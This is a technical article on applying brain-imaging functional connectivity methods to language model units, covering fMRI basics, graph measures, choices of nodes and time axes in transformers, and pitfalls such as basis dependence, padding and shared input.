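# Functional connectivity analysis of language model neurons

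## Functional connectivity in brains and the parts of a language model

Functional connectivity is the statistical dependence between the activity of two parts of a system over time, most often measured as a correlation. Neuroscientists developed the idea for brain recordings. If the signals of two brain regions rise and fall together, the regions count as functionally connected, whatever the reason. Since late 2023, researchers have applied such brain-imaging methods to large language models, the neural networks that generate text by predicting it piece by piece. They run a text through a model, record how its internal units respond to each piece, and look for units that respond together. From these correlations they can build a graph and search it for unusually well-connected units and densely linked groups. Some researchers also draw conclusions about brains. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration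 of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found sets of units that recur across texts, and suggested that language models may share basic principles of organization with biological brains. Whether such conclusions hold depends on what the methods measure in a brain, and on which part of a model is treated as the counterpart of a brain region.

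### The fMRI signal

Most of these methods come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly. Active neurons use more oxygen, and within about two seconds local blood flow rises by more than the extra oxygen use requires. The fresh blood flushes out deoxygenated haemoglobin, which distorts the scanner's magnetic field, so the image brightens slightly at that spot. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, put the typical change at 0.6–0.8% of the baseline signal. The change peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and fades over the next ten seconds or so.

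The scanner images the brain every few seconds. Each image consists of voxels, volumes typically a few millimetres across, and each voxel yields one time series. A voxel pools the activity of thousands of neurons or more, along with glial cells and blood vessels. Logothetis, in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, considers this pooling a more serious limit than any hardware limit, because the signal reflects the mass action of neurons and can hide overlapping populations that do different things. Koc and colleagues explain that the signal also follows the input to a region and the processing within it more closely than the spikes neurons use to communicate over long distances. Researchers who study a language model have neither difficulty, because they can read the exact output of every unit at every step.

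Neuroscientists use fMRI in two ways. One is in task experiments, which often use a block design. For example, the participant might alternate between tapping a finger for 30 seconds and resting for 30 seconds. For each voxel, the researchers fit a linear model, *Y* = *Xβ* + *ε*, where *Y* is the recorded time series, *X* is the response expected from the timing of the blocks, *β* is the weight of that response, and *ε* is the error. A voxel counts as active in the task if its *β* is reliably different from zero.

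In a resting-state experiment the participant has no task, but the signal still drifts up and down at frequencies below 0.1 Hz. Researchers compare the signals of different regions, usually with the Pearson correlation. This is the product of the two series' deviations from their means, averaged over time and divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the series rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 when they move in exact proportion but in opposite directions, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Correlating all pairs of *n* regions gives an *n* × *n* matrix. Groups of regions with strongly correlated signals form resting-state networks, such as the sensorimotor network or the default mode network, which is most active when a person is not attending to an outside task.

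These correlations can easily arise by accident. A small head movement changes the signal in many voxels at once. A deep breath changes the carbon dioxide level in the blood, which changes the width of blood vessels across the brain, so signals from regions that don't communicate can rise and fall together. Researchers doing resting-state studies therefore spend much of their effort removing these shared signals before computing correlations.

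### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Structural connectivity is the physical wiring, which consists of nerve fibres in a brain and weights in an artificial network. In living humans, researchers estimate it with diffusion imaging, which tracks how water moves along bundles of fibres. According to *Cerebellar Contributions to Cerebral Connectivity in Severe Mental Illness*, the standard method cannot separate fibres that cross within a voxel, and reconstructions of long-range pathways miss real pathways and include false ones.

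Friston, Moran and Seth (2013) give the standard definitions of the other two kinds in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between two systems, whatever its cause, and researchers detect it by rejecting the hypothesis that the systems' time series are independent. Effective connectivity is the influence of one system on another. It always has a direction, and estimating it requires an explicit causal model.

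Two units can be strongly correlated even when neither directly influences the other. Suppose that unit X drives unit Y and Y drives unit Z, and that both relations are linear with independent noise and a correlation of 0.8. Then X and Z have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, although X has no direct influence on Z. A researcher who draws an edge for every correlation above 0.5 would connect all three units in a triangle, although the real connections form a chain. If Y instead drives both X and Z, again with correlations of 0.8, the correlation matrix is the same, so it can't be used to distinguish the two arrangements. Indirect connections also produce extra correlations in larger networks. *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* shows a sparse matrix of causal connections beside the much fuller matrix of correlations that results from it.

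Neuroscientists have two main ways to get closer to causes. The first is Granger causality. A series X "Granger-causes" Y if adding the past of X to the past of Y and any other recorded series improves the prediction of Y. Friston and colleagues still class this as a directed form of functional connectivity, because it detects a dependence between measurements. The second is dynamic causal modelling, in which the researcher writes down equations for hidden neural states, fits several rival versions to the data and compares them. The choice of hidden states matters. In one anaesthesia study that Friston and colleagues describe, a model with an unrecorded source in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, did better than models restricted to the recorded cortical regions.

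Connectivity is much easier to study in a language model than in a brain. The structural connectivity is known exactly, because the weights are stored in a file. Researchers can test for a causal influence by ablation, which means switching a unit off, running the same text again and comparing the outputs. They can therefore treat a correlation between two units as a hypothesis and check it directly, so researchers who stop at the correlation leave out the easier half of the work.

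### Graph measures on six nodes

A researcher can treat a matrix of connections as a graph, with regions or units as nodes and connections as edges. For example, a graph with six nodes, A to F, could have seven edges: three joining A, B and C to one another, three joining D, E and F to one another, and one joining C to D.

| Node | Neighbours | Degree | Clustering | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
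| A | B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | A, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | A, B, D | 3 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| D | C, E, F | 3 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| E | D, F | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| F | D, E | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The **degree** of a node is the number of its edges. When edges have weights, researchers add up the weights instead and often call the total the node's strength. A **hub** is a node with unusually many or unusually strong connections, and in this small graph C and D come closest. Some researchers instead define a hub as a node that lies on unusually many shortest paths. C stands out more by that criterion, because it lies on the shortest path for six of the ten pairs of other nodes.

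A **community**, or module, is a group of nodes more densely connected to each other than a stated null model predicts. The null model might be a random graph in which every node keeps its degree. The triangles ABC and DEF are the obvious candidates here. Modularity is a score that measures how much the connections within communities exceed the null model's prediction.

The **participation coefficient** measures how evenly a node spreads its edges over the communities. If a node has *k* edges, of which *k*ₛ go to community *s*, its coefficient is 1 − Σₛ(*k*ₛ/*k*)². Node C has two edges within its own triangle and one outside, so its coefficient is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 4/9, or 0.44. Node A has all its edges within its own community and scores 0. A hub with a high value is called a connector hub and is important for communication between communities, while a hub with a low value is called a provincial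 hub.

**Path length** is the number of edges on the shortest route between two nodes. In the toy graph, seven pairs of nodes are one step apart, four are two steps apart and four are three steps apart, so the mean path length is 27/15 = 1.8. The **clustering** coefficient of a node is the share of pairs among its neighbours that are themselves connected by an edge. A's neighbours, B and C, are connected, so A's coefficient is 1. C has three pairs of neighbours, and only A and B are connected, so its coefficient is 1/3. The average over all nodes is 0.78. A sparse network is called a small world if its mean path length is about the same as a random network's but its clustering is higher. A small-world index combines these two comparisons into one number.

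**Global efficiency** is the average of 1/*d* over all pairs of nodes, where *d* is the path length between them. It is about 0.69 here. Unlike the mean path length, it stays finite when a graph is disconnected, because an unreachable pair counts as zero. Removing the edge between C and D leaves no route between the two triangles, so the mean path length becomes infinite, while the efficiency drops to 0.40. Removing the edge between A and B lowers the efficiency only to 0.66.

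These measures got their meaning from graphs of physical connections, where a path is a route that a signal can take. A path in a graph of correlations may not be such a route. The chain from X to Y to Z has a clustering coefficient of zero in the wiring diagram and one in the thresholded correlation graph, only because the graphs were made differently.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of **tokens** (words or pieces of words). For example, the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and passes it through 12 **layers**. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running sum is the token's **residual stream**, and each of its 768 coordinates is a residual dimension. After the last layer, the model converts the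 vector into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has two blocks. In the attention block, parallel units called **attention heads** move information between token positions. A head at the current position computes a set of weights over this token and the earlier ones, and brings in a mixture of what it finds there, weighted accordingly. GPT-2 has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. The second block is a feed-forward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately:

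MLP(*x*) = *W*₂ · *σ*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

The matrix *W*₁ widens the vector, often fourfold. In GPT-2, it goes from 768 to 3,072 values. The nonlinear function *σ* acts on each of these values, and *W*₂ brings the result back to 768. An **MLP neuron** is one of the 3,072 hidden units in each layer, measured after *σ*. The 12 layers have 36,864 MLP neurons in total.

The word "neuron" is ambiguous here. Liu and colleagues use it for the coordinates of the finished output, MLP(*x*), and *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the coordinates of a layer's hidden state. Both are residual dimensions, as defined above. There are fewer residual dimensions than MLP neurons, and each one receives contributions from many MLP neurons.

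Tokens serve as the time axis. A text of 500 tokens gives every residual dimension and every MLP neuron a series of 500 values, which a researcher can correlate just like the series of two voxels. An attention head produces a vector at each token, so the researcher must first reduce it to a single number. A slow blood response does not blur these series, as it does in fMRI. But token order is only loosely like time in a brain, where the connections are largely reciprocal and activity circulates. In a transformer, information passes from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, and can return to the lower layers only through a newly generated token. A language model also has no resting state to record. Shanahan points out in *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity* that a conversational agent built on a language model is dormant until a user gives it input, while the brain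 stays active even under anaesthesia.

### Hubs, modules and the connective core

Theorists of cognition are interested in hubs and modules because of an old puzzle about integration. Modules suggest specialization, yet an animal must sometimes combine modules it has never used together. In 2012, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan illustrated this in *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* with Betty, a crow that bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Her brain had to combine what she knew about pliable materials with what she knew about retrieving food with tools, with no prior indication that the two were related.

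Shanahan treats this as a problem of forming coalitions among brain processes. Wiring every process directly to every other would be impractical, since a hundred processes would need 4,950 links. If they all connect to a common core, a hundred links are enough. He hypothesizes that brains contain such a connective core, a small set of hub regions that are richly connected to each other and central to the whole network. He gives it three roles. The first is broadcast, in which activity in the core spreads to most of the forebrain so that every process relevant to the situation can respond. The second is coupling, in which any two processes can influence each other through the core. The third is competition, in which rival coalitions compete for the core's limited capacity until one wins and determines what the animal does. The proposal gives an anatomical form to global workspace theory, according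 to which information becomes conscious when a brain-wide broadcast makes it available to many specialized processes.

The anatomical part of the hypothesis has good support. Studies of the physical connections in human, macaque and cat brains all found a pronounced core of hubs. Shanahan and a team of bird neuroanatomists then assembled a connection matrix for the pigeon, whose brain is organized very differently from a mammal's, and *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* reports five interconnected hub nodes there too. The functional part is less secure, because regions that are well placed to broadcast do not necessarily do so. Shanahan also observed in 2012 that the existing computer models of the workspace did not yet address how coalitions form. There is also some evidence that the core is not a fixed set of regions. *Connective Core Structures in Cognitive Networks*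 compares people at rest with people doing two standard tests of attention and memory, and reports that one part of the core stayed the same in all three conditions while another part changed with the task.

A graph of correlated units in a language model will nearly always contain some hubs, but their presence does not show that the model has a connective core. The argument for a core in the brain begins from structural connectivity. Shanahan argues that one brain region can directly influence another only if a physical connection exists between them, and that the wiring is therefore good evidence of where influence flows. A hub in a correlation graph may just be a unit that follows the same signal as many other units. To show that a hub is comparable to the connective core, a study would have to show that information passes through it on its way from one process to another and, for the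 third role, that processes also compete for it. A transformer may not need hubs for this purpose, since every block writes to the residual stream and every later block can read from it.

### From Galactica-125M to the work of 2026

The first study in this line, *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks* (Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues, 2023), applied the block design to Galactica-125M, a small language model from Meta. It did not correlate units with each other. The team had ChatGPT write sets of 100 short prompts on political science, medical imaging, paleontology, archeology and pathology, and further sets on random other topics. Each experiment alternated ten "on" blocks about one field with eleven "off" blocks about random topics. Each block was a single prompt, and the model generated up to ten tokens in response. Two control experiments replaced the "on" blocks with strings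 of random words or a second set of random topics. The team ran all seven experiments five times with different prompts.

They saved 259,744 layer outputs for every generated token and fitted a linear model to each output's series, with a baseline and one regressor coded 0 for "off" and 1 for "on". They counted an output as active if it passed a threshold of *p* = 0.0001 after correction for the number of tests. This method requires only 259,744 fits per experiment, whereas correlating every pair of outputs would require about 34 billion comparisons.

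Each field activated its own set of outputs. The sets overlapped somewhat, most of all for medical imaging and pathology, but repeated runs on one field overlapped much more than runs on different fields. The team then held back one run and defined a template for each field from the outputs active in at least three of the other four. In the held-out run, the template with the largest share of active outputs identified the right field in all five cases.

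The linear model treats successive tokens of one answer as independent when they are not, which makes the *p*-values too small. The controls largely address this problem, since random input activated few outputs, and none consistently enough to enter a template. It is less clear whether the outputs respond to a prompt's subject or its vocabulary. Prompts about fossils share both, and although Nencka and colleagues told ChatGPT to use no word more than ten times in a set, the design cannot separate the two. The design also provides little evidence about connectivity. Two outputs that both respond to pathology may not influence each other, so the study's "functional networks" are lists of units that respond to the same kind of prompt.

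Later studies examined relations between the units. In 2025 Liu and colleagues applied independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into statistically independent sources, to the MLP outputs of GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for communities among blocks of weights in Llama 2 and related models. They linked the blocks through the skills that test datasets require, not through correlated activity. Zheng and colleagues, in a version of their paper dated January 2026, computed the Pearson correlations between residual dimensions over the tokens of a text. They then trained small predictors to estimate, from the correlation matrix alone, how well the model had predicted that text.

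## Choosing the units and the time series

A functional connectivity study begins by defining its units and its time points. The choice of unit can change the number of nodes in the graph by a factor of 256. For GPT-2, the graph has 144 nodes if the units are attention heads, 768 if they are the residual dimensions of one layer, 9,216 if they are the output dimensions of all the MLP blocks, and 36,864 if they are the MLP neurons.

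### What researchers use as nodes

Zheng and colleagues take their residual dimensions from one layer at a time. Liu and colleagues pool the MLP outputs of all layers, which gives 9,216 "neurons" in GPT-2 (12 layers times 768 output dimensions). *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses MLP neurons in the strict sense, meaning the activations after the nonlinearity. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (Deng and Jin) uses the features of transcoders, separate networks that use many rarely active units to imitate an MLP block. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) uses attention heads, and reduces the vector each head produces at each token to its length, the L2 norm. Bhandari and colleagues use whole weight matrices.

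| Study | Node | Number of nodes | Values for each node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Residual dimension (hidden state) | 768 (GPT-2) to 5,120 (Qwen2.5-14B) | 256–1,024 tokens of supplied text |
| Liu and colleagues | Residual dimension (MLP output) | 9,216 in GPT-2 | Tokens of supplied text |
| Shilov and colleagues | MLP neuron | 14,336 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B | Last token of each of 10 million prompts |
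| Deng and Jin | Transcoder feature | 16,384 per layer in two Gemma 3 models | 1 million tokens of supplied text |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Norm of a head's output | One per head | 100 generated tokens per prompt |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Weight matrix | Seven per layer in Llama 2 | 174 datasets |

These choices affect what a correlation can mean. The hidden state is a running sum, so the value of a residual dimension in layer 7 is its value in layer 6 plus whatever layer 7 added. The two values usually correlate for that reason alone. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by staying within one layer, while Liu and colleagues can pool all layers because they record only what each block adds.

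MLP outputs have a different problem, because all 768 outputs of a GPT-2 block are weighted sums of the same 3,072 neurons. If only one neuron were active, with activity *a*(*t*) at token *t*, output *i* would be *wᵢa*(*t*) + *bᵢ*, and every pair of outputs would correlate at +1 or −1. A real block has many active neurons, but when 40 outputs rise and fall together, the cause may still be a single neuron that feeds them all.

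The norm of a head's output discards its direction. If a head wrote one vector after nouns and the opposite vector after verbs, its recorded activity would be constant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they use experts instead of heads. Experts are parallel feed-forward networks, and the model activates only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses attention heads as nodes, but treats its graph measures as supplementary evidence because they depend on how the graph is constructed.

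A weight matrix has no activity, so Bhandari and colleagues gave each matrix 174 values in place of a time series, one for each dataset. For each dataset, they pruned the weights that mattered least for it and recorded the share of each matrix that remained. They scaled this share down if the model's accuracy had changed.

### Basis dependence

A voxel is a place in the brain. A residual dimension is one axis of a coordinate system, and the model could compute the same function in many other coordinate systems. Let *Q* be a matrix that rotates the residual stream, so that *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity. To compensate, *W*₁, which reads from the stream, becomes *W*₁*Q*ᵀ, and *W*₂ and *b*₂, which write to it, become *QW*₂ and *Qb*₂. For a rotated input *Qx*, the MLP block then adds

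*QW*₂ · *σ*(*W*₁*Q*ᵀ*Qx* + *b*₁) + *Qb*₂ = *Q* · MLP(*x*)

The rotation cancels before the nonlinearity, so the nonlinearity's inputs are unchanged (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Attention blocks allow the same substitution. The embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix must use the same rotation because they share one stream (*ARO*, 2026). *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that, under these conditions, the rotated model gives the same output as the original for every input.

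Many recent models, including Qwen2.5, apply RMSNorm before each block. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square value, which a rotation leaves unchanged. It also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, but this scale can be merged into the next matrix before the rotation. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and so removes the component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. One can rotate GPT-2 only after rewriting it in an equivalent form with RMSNorm.

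The correlations do change. Suppose that two residual dimensions, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are uncorrelated over a text and have variances of 4 and 1. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

*y*₁ = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2 and *y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2

Each new coordinate has a variance of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. A researcher who draws an edge for every correlation above 0.5 would find no edge in the original model and one in the rotated model, although both models give the same output for every input. When the variances are very unequal, even a slight rotation can produce a strong correlation. If *x*₁ has a standard deviation 100 times that of *x*₂, rotating by five degrees produces a correlation of 0.99.

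For any text, rotating the residual dimensions to their principal components removes every correlation between them. So however many hubs and communities a graph of residual dimensions contains, an equivalent model exists whose graph over the same text has no edges.

Some results about residual dimensions can hold even if the axes are arbitrary. Zheng and colleagues predict a model's performance on a text from the whole correlation matrix. If they used covariances instead, a linear predictor could do equally well in any rotated basis, because a rotation only recombines the entries of the covariance matrix. Such a result describes the layer as a whole, whereas a claim that dimension 400 is a hub needs evidence that this particular axis is special. One check is to apply a random rotation to the recorded activations and repeat the analysis. If the same pattern of hubs or communities appears,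 it does not depend on the original dimensions.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measure the norm of a head's output before the head's output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. Rotations do not change this norm. However, multiplying the head's value matrix by an invertible matrix and its output matrix by the inverse can change it, even though the model's computation stays the same. The norm of the vector the head adds to the stream does not change under either operation.

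### Units after a nonlinearity

MLP neurons are better candidates for natural units, because *σ* acts on each value separately. ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so it can't cancel as it does in the residual stream. Permuting the units does commute with an elementwise nonlinearity, which *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) relies on, but it only relabels the nodes of the graph.

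Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two vectors of input weights, called "gate" and "up". The neuron's activation is *σ*(*g*) · *u*, where *g* and *u* are the products of these vectors with the input, and it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that the two signs correspond to different, nearly perpendicular input directions, and count each neuron as two units. A correlation over the signed series mixes these two units. The sign is also arbitrary, because reversing a neuron's "up" vector and its output weights leaves the model's output unchanged but reverses the sign of all the neuron's correlations.

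Shilov and colleagues multiply each neuron's raw activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction and take the absolute value. This estimates how much the neuron influences that prediction, and it does not depend on the model's sign convention.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on an automated interpretability test when the samples came from their highest activations, but noticeably worse when the samples came from the whole range. A Pearson correlation uses the whole range, so it includes the activations that are hardest to interpret.

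Residual dimensions are not wholly arbitrary either, because training can favour particular axes even if the finished model doesn't depend on them. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, scales each weight's update according to the size of that weight's past gradients. These sizes depend on the axes, so a model that started training in a rotated basis would not learn a rotated version of the same weights, as it would with plain gradient descent. Adam can therefore align structure with the axes, though this alone does not show how much aligned structure there is.

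Outlier dimensions are more direct evidence that some axes are special. These are a few residual dimensions with much larger values than the rest, the most extreme of which are called massive activations. They make it hard to compress a model's activations to 4-bit numbers, and *QuaRot* (2024) removes them by rotating the model. The rotation helps because the large values are concentrated on particular axes. But outliers make only a handful of axes special, so they give no reason to treat the hundreds of others as separate units.

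### Transcoder features

Researchers replace neurons with learned features mainly because neurons are polysemantic. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a vector of activations from a small number of active features. A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, also using a small number of active features. Deng and Jin used skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output. They took them from Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models.

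How features are selected can affect the graph as much as how they are defined. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) uses sparse-autoencoder features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 in each layer. It removes every feature that is active on more than 1% of tokens, because such features are often too generic to interpret. This filter is reasonable in a search for specific concepts, but in a search for hubs it would remove some of the most likely candidates.

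It is less clear that the features are units of the model at all. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 openly available transcoders with the MLP blocks they approximate. In late layers, roughly half of feature activations came from near-copies of single MLP neurons, with input and output weights that closely matched the neuron's. To examine the remaining features, they trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, differing only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of these were near-copies of neurons. When each had a million features, only about 22,000 had a match.

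A graph of transcoder features may therefore consist mostly of nodes that another training run would not have produced. The share of such nodes could be different in Deng and Jin's graphs. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested their own transcoders on a larger model, and they also found that a second type of transcoder had a substantial number of recurring features that were not copies of neurons. Training a second transcoder and repeating Deng and Jin's analysis would show how many of their nodes are unstable.

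Duplicate features in a transcoder can also create edges, because two features that copy the same neuron with the same sign will be active together. In one large transcoder, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a matched neuron typically had two features, one for each sign, and occasionally an extra copy.

Transcoders do have an advantage over neurons with rare, specific patterns. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best-matching neuron in almost none. It is uncertain whether the model uses such features. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the transcoder and the original MLP respond to small changes in the input, scoring their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The features that copy neurons scored about the same on their own, while all the other features together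 scored about 0.05.

### Token position as time

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues note that time in a transformer can be interpreted in several ways, and they treat each generated token as one step. Depth could also be the time axis, since layer 1 finishes with a token before layer 2 begins, but GPT-2 would give a series of only 12 values, one per layer, which is too short for a useful correlation. When token position is the time axis, correlating a unit in layer 3 with one in layer 9 still compares values from different stages of processing at each token.

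Language models have no blood-flow delay, but attention can carry a token's effects to much later positions. A unit that responds to an opening bracket at token 10 may influence another unit at token 40, and correlating the two units' values at the same token can miss this.

The Pearson correlation does not depend on the order of the tokens. Shuffling them in the same way for every unit leaves all correlations unchanged, so the "time series" is a sample of tokens. Order matters only for measures that relate one step to the next, such as those of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. Shilov and colleagues score each neuron only at the last token of each prompt, so its ten million values come from separate prompts and have no meaningful order.

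A researcher could try to imitate a resting state by feeding the model random tokens or letting it write freely from an empty prompt, but these are also stimuli. Zheng and colleagues averaged correlation matrices over a large collection of web texts and called the recurring hubs a default network. The model was predicting text throughout, so the average captures what the texts have in common rather than the model at rest.

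### Length, padding and the first token

Short texts give noisy correlations. If tokens were independent, the correlation between two unrelated units would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*T* for a text of *T* tokens. That is 0.10 for 100 tokens, 0.06 for 256 and 0.03 for 1,024. Neighbouring tokens are often similar, which usually widens the spread.

Graphs from texts of different lengths can therefore differ even if the units behave the same way. This could affect a study like Zheng and colleagues', whose texts range from 256 to 1,024 tokens. Longer texts give the model more context and tend to be easier to predict. Since text length affects the spread of the correlations, a predictor could use that spread to estimate length, and base its estimate of the model's performance partly on length. Using texts of equal length would rule this out.

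A neuroscientist who needs more data can scan for longer, but GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens at once. Researchers can get a longer time series by joining recordings from several texts, as Liu and colleagues did with sets of 100, but differences between the texts then affect the correlations. For example, two units that are unrelated within every text will correlate if both are more active in code than in news. Subtracting each unit's mean within each text before joining the recordings removes this effect, which is the right choice if the study is about activity within texts.

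Padding can also create false correlations. To process several texts together, software extends the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens, and the model computes activations at those positions too. Suppose that two units are uncorrelated over 300 real tokens, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that both have the value 3 at 100 padding tokens. Over all 400 positions, their covariance is 0.25 × 0.75 × 3² = 1.69 and their variance is 0.75 + 1.69 = 2.44, so their correlation is 0.69. Researchers therefore have to discard the padding positions before computing correlations.

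A single real token can have a similar effect. If two units both have the value 100 at the first of 500 tokens, and are otherwise uncorrelated with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.95. Massive activations often do occur at the first token, and Zheng and colleagues' formula includes that token. The first token also differs between models, since some add a start-of-text marker and others begin with the first word of the text. The simplest precaution is to compute the correlations with and without the first token and report both.

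### Generated and supplied text

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues record the model's activations while it answers prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue. Most of the other studies run the model on existing text. The same sequence of tokens produces the same activations, apart from rounding differences, whether the model generated it or a researcher supplied it, because the activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it.

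When models generate their own text, two models will usually answer the same prompt in different words, and so will one model before and after an ablation. A difference between their graphs may then come from the words rather than the units. Generated text can also become repetitive, which makes the activations of many units rise and fall together. Supplied text keeps the words constant, but it may contain passages that the model would hardly ever produce. The two approaches can be combined. To measure how ablation changed a model's predictions, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had the intact model write the answer and then supplied that text to the ablated one.

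## Turning activity into a graph

After choosing the units and texts, the researcher has a table of activity with one row per unit and one column per token. To turn the table into a graph, they measure how strongly the rows in each pair depend on each other and decide which of these values count as edges.

### The correlation matrix

Most researchers use the Pearson correlation. If unit *i* has the value *xᵢ*(*t*) at token *t* and the mean *x̄ᵢ* over the text, its correlation with unit *j* is

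*ρᵢⱼ* = Σₜ (*xᵢ*(*t*) − *x̄ᵢ*)(*xⱼ*(*t*) − *x̄ⱼ*) / √[Σₜ (*xᵢ*(*t*) − *x̄ᵢ*)² · Σₜ (*xⱼ*(*t*) − *x̄ⱼ*)²]

Zheng and colleagues apply this formula to every pair of residual dimensions in a layer and use the signed results as edge weights. A layer of GPT-2 has 294,528 such pairs, and a layer of Qwen2.5-14B has about 13 million.

A single text contains little information about so many pairs. At 256 tokens, the 294,528 correlations in GPT-2 come from only 196,608 recorded values. In *Introduction to correlation networks*, Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023) explain that the matrix is singular when there are fewer samples than nodes. Some weighted sums of the units then appear constant, even if they would vary over a longer text. The matrix is singular for every text in Zheng and colleagues' larger models, which have more than 1,024 units per layer. Their predictors learn from about 10,000 matrices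 per model, so they can tolerate noise in each one, but a claim about a particular edge in a particular text is much less secure. One remedy that Masuda and colleagues describe is shrinkage, which mixes the measured matrix with a simpler one, such as the identity matrix.

Researchers also have to decide how to handle negative correlations. Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2024), in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, take absolute values and note that there is no accepted standard. For language models, the choice should depend on the unit. Reversing the sign of a residual dimension, along with the weights that read and write it, leaves the model's output unchanged. The sign of a correlation between residual dimensions is therefore arbitrary, and absolute values are safer. The sign is meaningful for GPT-2's MLP neurons, because the nonlinearity treats positive and negative inputs differently.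 If two of these neurons are negatively correlated, one tends to be more active when the other is less active, and taking the absolute value would connect them as if they were active together.

Researchers can use measures other than the Pearson correlation. A rank correlation limits the influence of a few extreme values. Mutual information can detect nonlinear dependence, although for normally distributed signals it depends only on the absolute value of the Pearson correlation. For features that are rarely active, researchers can count how often two of them are active at the same token and compare that count with the number expected by chance.

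### Correlation from shared input

Two units in the same layer can't influence each other within a forward pass, the single run in which a model processes its input. Each computes its value from the layer's input, and the result goes only to higher layers. Any correlation between the two units therefore comes from the input they share.

Suppose two units both read a signal *s* with variance 4, and each adds independent noise with variance 1. In a language model, this "noise" would be whatever else each unit responds to. Each unit then has variance 5. Only the shared signal contributes to their covariance, which is 4, so their correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. Ablating one unit would leave the other unchanged. If a hundred units in the layer read the same signal this way, the graph has 4,950 edges of weight 0.8, all produced by one signal that does not appear in the graph.

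The shared signal can be as simple as the type of token. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models* (He, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) applies Zheng and colleagues' method to models that process images and text together, and states that its graphs are not literal wiring diagrams. When a graph combines both types of token, two units that are both more active on image tokens can get an edge even if they are unrelated within each type, just as combining code and news can create a correlation. He and colleagues also build a separate graph for each type, where this edge would disappear.

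A more general way to remove shared signals is **partial correlation**, the correlation that remains between two units when the researcher holds other units constant. For a single third unit *k*, it is

*ρᵢⱼ·ₖ* = (*ρᵢⱼ* − *ρᵢₖρⱼₖ*) / √[(1 − *ρᵢₖ*²)(1 − *ρⱼₖ*²)]

In the chain from X to Y to Z, with correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64, the partial correlation between X and Z is zero, so the false edge disappears. For *n* units that share the signal *s* as above, the partial correlation between any two, holding all the others constant, is 4/(4*n* − 3), which is 0.44 for three units, 0.11 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. It falls because *s* can be estimated more precisely from a larger number of units.

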